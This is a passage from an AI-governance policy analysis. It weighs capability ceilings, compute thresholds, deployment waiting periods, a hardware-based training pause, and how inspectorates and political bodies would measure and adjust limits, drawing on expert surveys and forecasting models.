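*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes basing regulation on companies instead of models, arguing that rules based on a model's characteristics go out of date quickly and that powerful systems now combine several models with other software. This is a good argument for examining everything a large developer builds, even if no single run crosses the compute line. A freeze would still need the line, because a small group with stolen weights could do dangerous work without being a large developer.

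### What experts said about combining thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society responded to 98 statements in autumn 2024. Respondents generally wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, and widely agreed that regulators should not use compute alone to judge whether a risk is unacceptable.

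The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds scored highest, at 1.56 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A single compute threshold scored −0.53. In a separate public consultation with 45 participants, 26 said compute should complement other thresholds, and only three thought it was enough alone.

The experts disagreed about the steps a freeze would most depend on. The statement that capability thresholds should be used to decide whether to pause development was among the most divisive. Private-sector respondents slightly opposed using compute to choose which systems to examine (−0.17), while the other respondents supported it (0.79). A freeze needs thresholds expressed as numbers or numerical ranges, but nearly a third of the experts had no view either way on whether thresholds should take that form.

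Schuett and colleagues also defined a capability threshold to take account of safeguards, so a company might legally cross a danger level if its protections were adequate. They called a limit on capability regardless of safeguards a "red line". A freeze is closer to a red line, so support for capability thresholds in the survey isn't necessarily support for a freeze. The responses are also two years old and predate most of the evidence on reasoning models.

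### Limiting speed instead of level

A ceiling holds capability fixed, while a speed limit slows its rise. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified capability level, so a speed limit of this kind also requires setting a level.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company couldn't use a new frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. In the passage quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the wait applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's commitment, which lasts 14 days and covers each model that "advances the frontier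 of capabilities". Neither passage includes a numerical threshold for capabilities or names a test. The two phrases could also cover different models, since a model that far surpasses its developer's last one may still be weaker than a rival's.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, has a more precise trigger. The wait applies when a model is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and above a minimum level that spares weak models. Suppose "substantially" means 4 index points and a developer improves its model by 3 points at a time. If inspectors compared each version only with the one before, none would ever have to wait. Under annawang's rule, the second version would be 6 points above the last model to wait, so it would have to wait too.

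The waiting period in that proposal starts when the developer sends an auditor a short fingerprint of the exact weights. Until the wait ended, the developer could keep training the model but could use it only for safety testing. annawang also cites an AI Futures Project idea to allow AI research only with models at least nine months old, which would require no capability test. This rule would be much easier to enforce, but it would delay harmless updates for as long as major advances.

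A vague trigger does less harm under a speed limit than under a ceiling. If inspectors wrongly decide that a model advances the frontier, the company loses a few months of using it for research under a speed limit, but it loses the model under a ceiling.

### How much a wait would slow things down

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a waiting period. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are short because companies continue their research with the best AI system already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the one being held back.

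Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, got similar results. He estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. His calculation assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous. A rule that covered fewer improvements would presumably cause shorter delays.

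The agreement between these estimates is weak confirmation, because they rely on the same family of models. The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed to automate coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows what horizon corresponds to full automation, and add estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers. According to ronbodkin, the model also assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate of about 180% a year and that AI's research judgement improves quickly. The 126-day figure is therefore better evidence of the effect's rough size than of its exact length.

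Delaying one stage of training may achieve even less. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Lifland's model puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

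Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require a waiting period of at least 90 days, counted only while the public can use the model. This would help with measurement, because outsiders could test the model before the developer used it to help build its successor. But it would also give more people access to strong models, so it fits badly with a freeze meant to keep such models from existing.

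Regulators who wanted to limit the speed of AI development would also need to measure it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes three measurements that Anthropic published in September 2026. They cover how much AI research AI does, how people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power between activities. Inc. Russia, reporting on a letter from AISI, says Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February.

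These figures could show that research is speeding up before the next model appears, but not whether a particular model exceeds a ceiling, because the share of work a company gives to AI depends on its habits as well as on the model. The division of computing power would be the easiest of the three for outsiders to verify.

### A pause built into the chips

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" that would limit training through hardware, so inspectors wouldn't need a capability score to enforce it. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus and said the pause might last ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training. Governments would register existing training chips, verify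 that nobody was using them for forbidden training, and phase them out as the new chips arrived.

Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, a number that would be very hard to hide. But fewer chips are needed as training methods improve. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, matching Astra in the same time would take about 11,000 chips after two years and 3,700 after three. Satellites can reliably spot a site with about 10,000 chips, so the plan would have to remove most training chips within a few years or restrict research on methods as well. Three of the researchers acknowledge in Mint that the pause's length depends partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

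The hardwired pause applies equally to broad and narrow training, because a chip with one model's weights built into it can't train that model further on anything, whether persuasion or formal proofs. Training small specialist models might still be possible, since it can be done on a single computer and may be impossible to detect. Larger narrow projects would have to move to what the researchers call scientific preserves, internationally governed sites where training chips would stay available for declared and transparent research.

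Someone would have to decide which projects to admit to a preserve. Training a general model on proofs there could also improve the model's planning, so the preserve's managers, like any other inspectors, would need to test models outside their declared domain. The plan also allows chips that run only approved models, and approval requires some kind of test. Capability measurement therefore matters much less for ordinary enforcement under the hardwired pause, but exceptions would still require it.

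It also lets people get more out of permitted models. A decade of producing fast inference chips would make long runs and large teams of agents much cheaper, and no limit on training would prevent that.

### Who measures and who changes the level

An inspectorate needs the power to withhold approval and enough staff to use it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a framework that would require CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed the evaluation deadline. The paper concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. Under a freeze, a model should stay locked if inspectors miss the deadline, and they should have enough funding that this rarely happens.

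Anthropic wants governments and industry to build up a supply of independent evaluators, with common standards, funding and access to models. Access may be the hardest to secure. thezvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators some access, but not the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Companies would object even more if the inspectors came from a rival state. An international inspectorate could have both states run the same tests on secured hardware, so that neither had to accept the other's score or hand over its model weights.

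The survey's respondents strongly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving the decision to governments (−0.42). One workable division would give a technical body control of the tests and a political body control of the ceiling. The technical body could replace leaked questions and recalibrate the index, but it would have to retest the anchor models each time to make sure these changes didn't move the ceiling.

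The authority could have good reasons to lower or raise the ceiling. In an example from the September breakout-time proposal, somebody leaks a method that makes training 20% more efficient. The authority might then order the strongest permitted model destroyed and lower the ceiling to the model before it. If somebody releases a downloadable model above the ceiling, deleting weaker closed models would achieve little, so the authority would reduce the number of chips that anyone may hold. Better safeguards could justify raising the ceiling, as under OpenAI's plan for successive limits.

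Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that giving a regulator the power to update its criteria doesn't make updating them easy. A fixed review date would help, as would different rules for raising and lowering the ceiling. The technical body could lower it temporarily when a leak or a new method cut the warning time, subject to a prompt political vote. Raising it should require every party's consent, because a stronger model that turned out to be a mistake would be very hard to take back.
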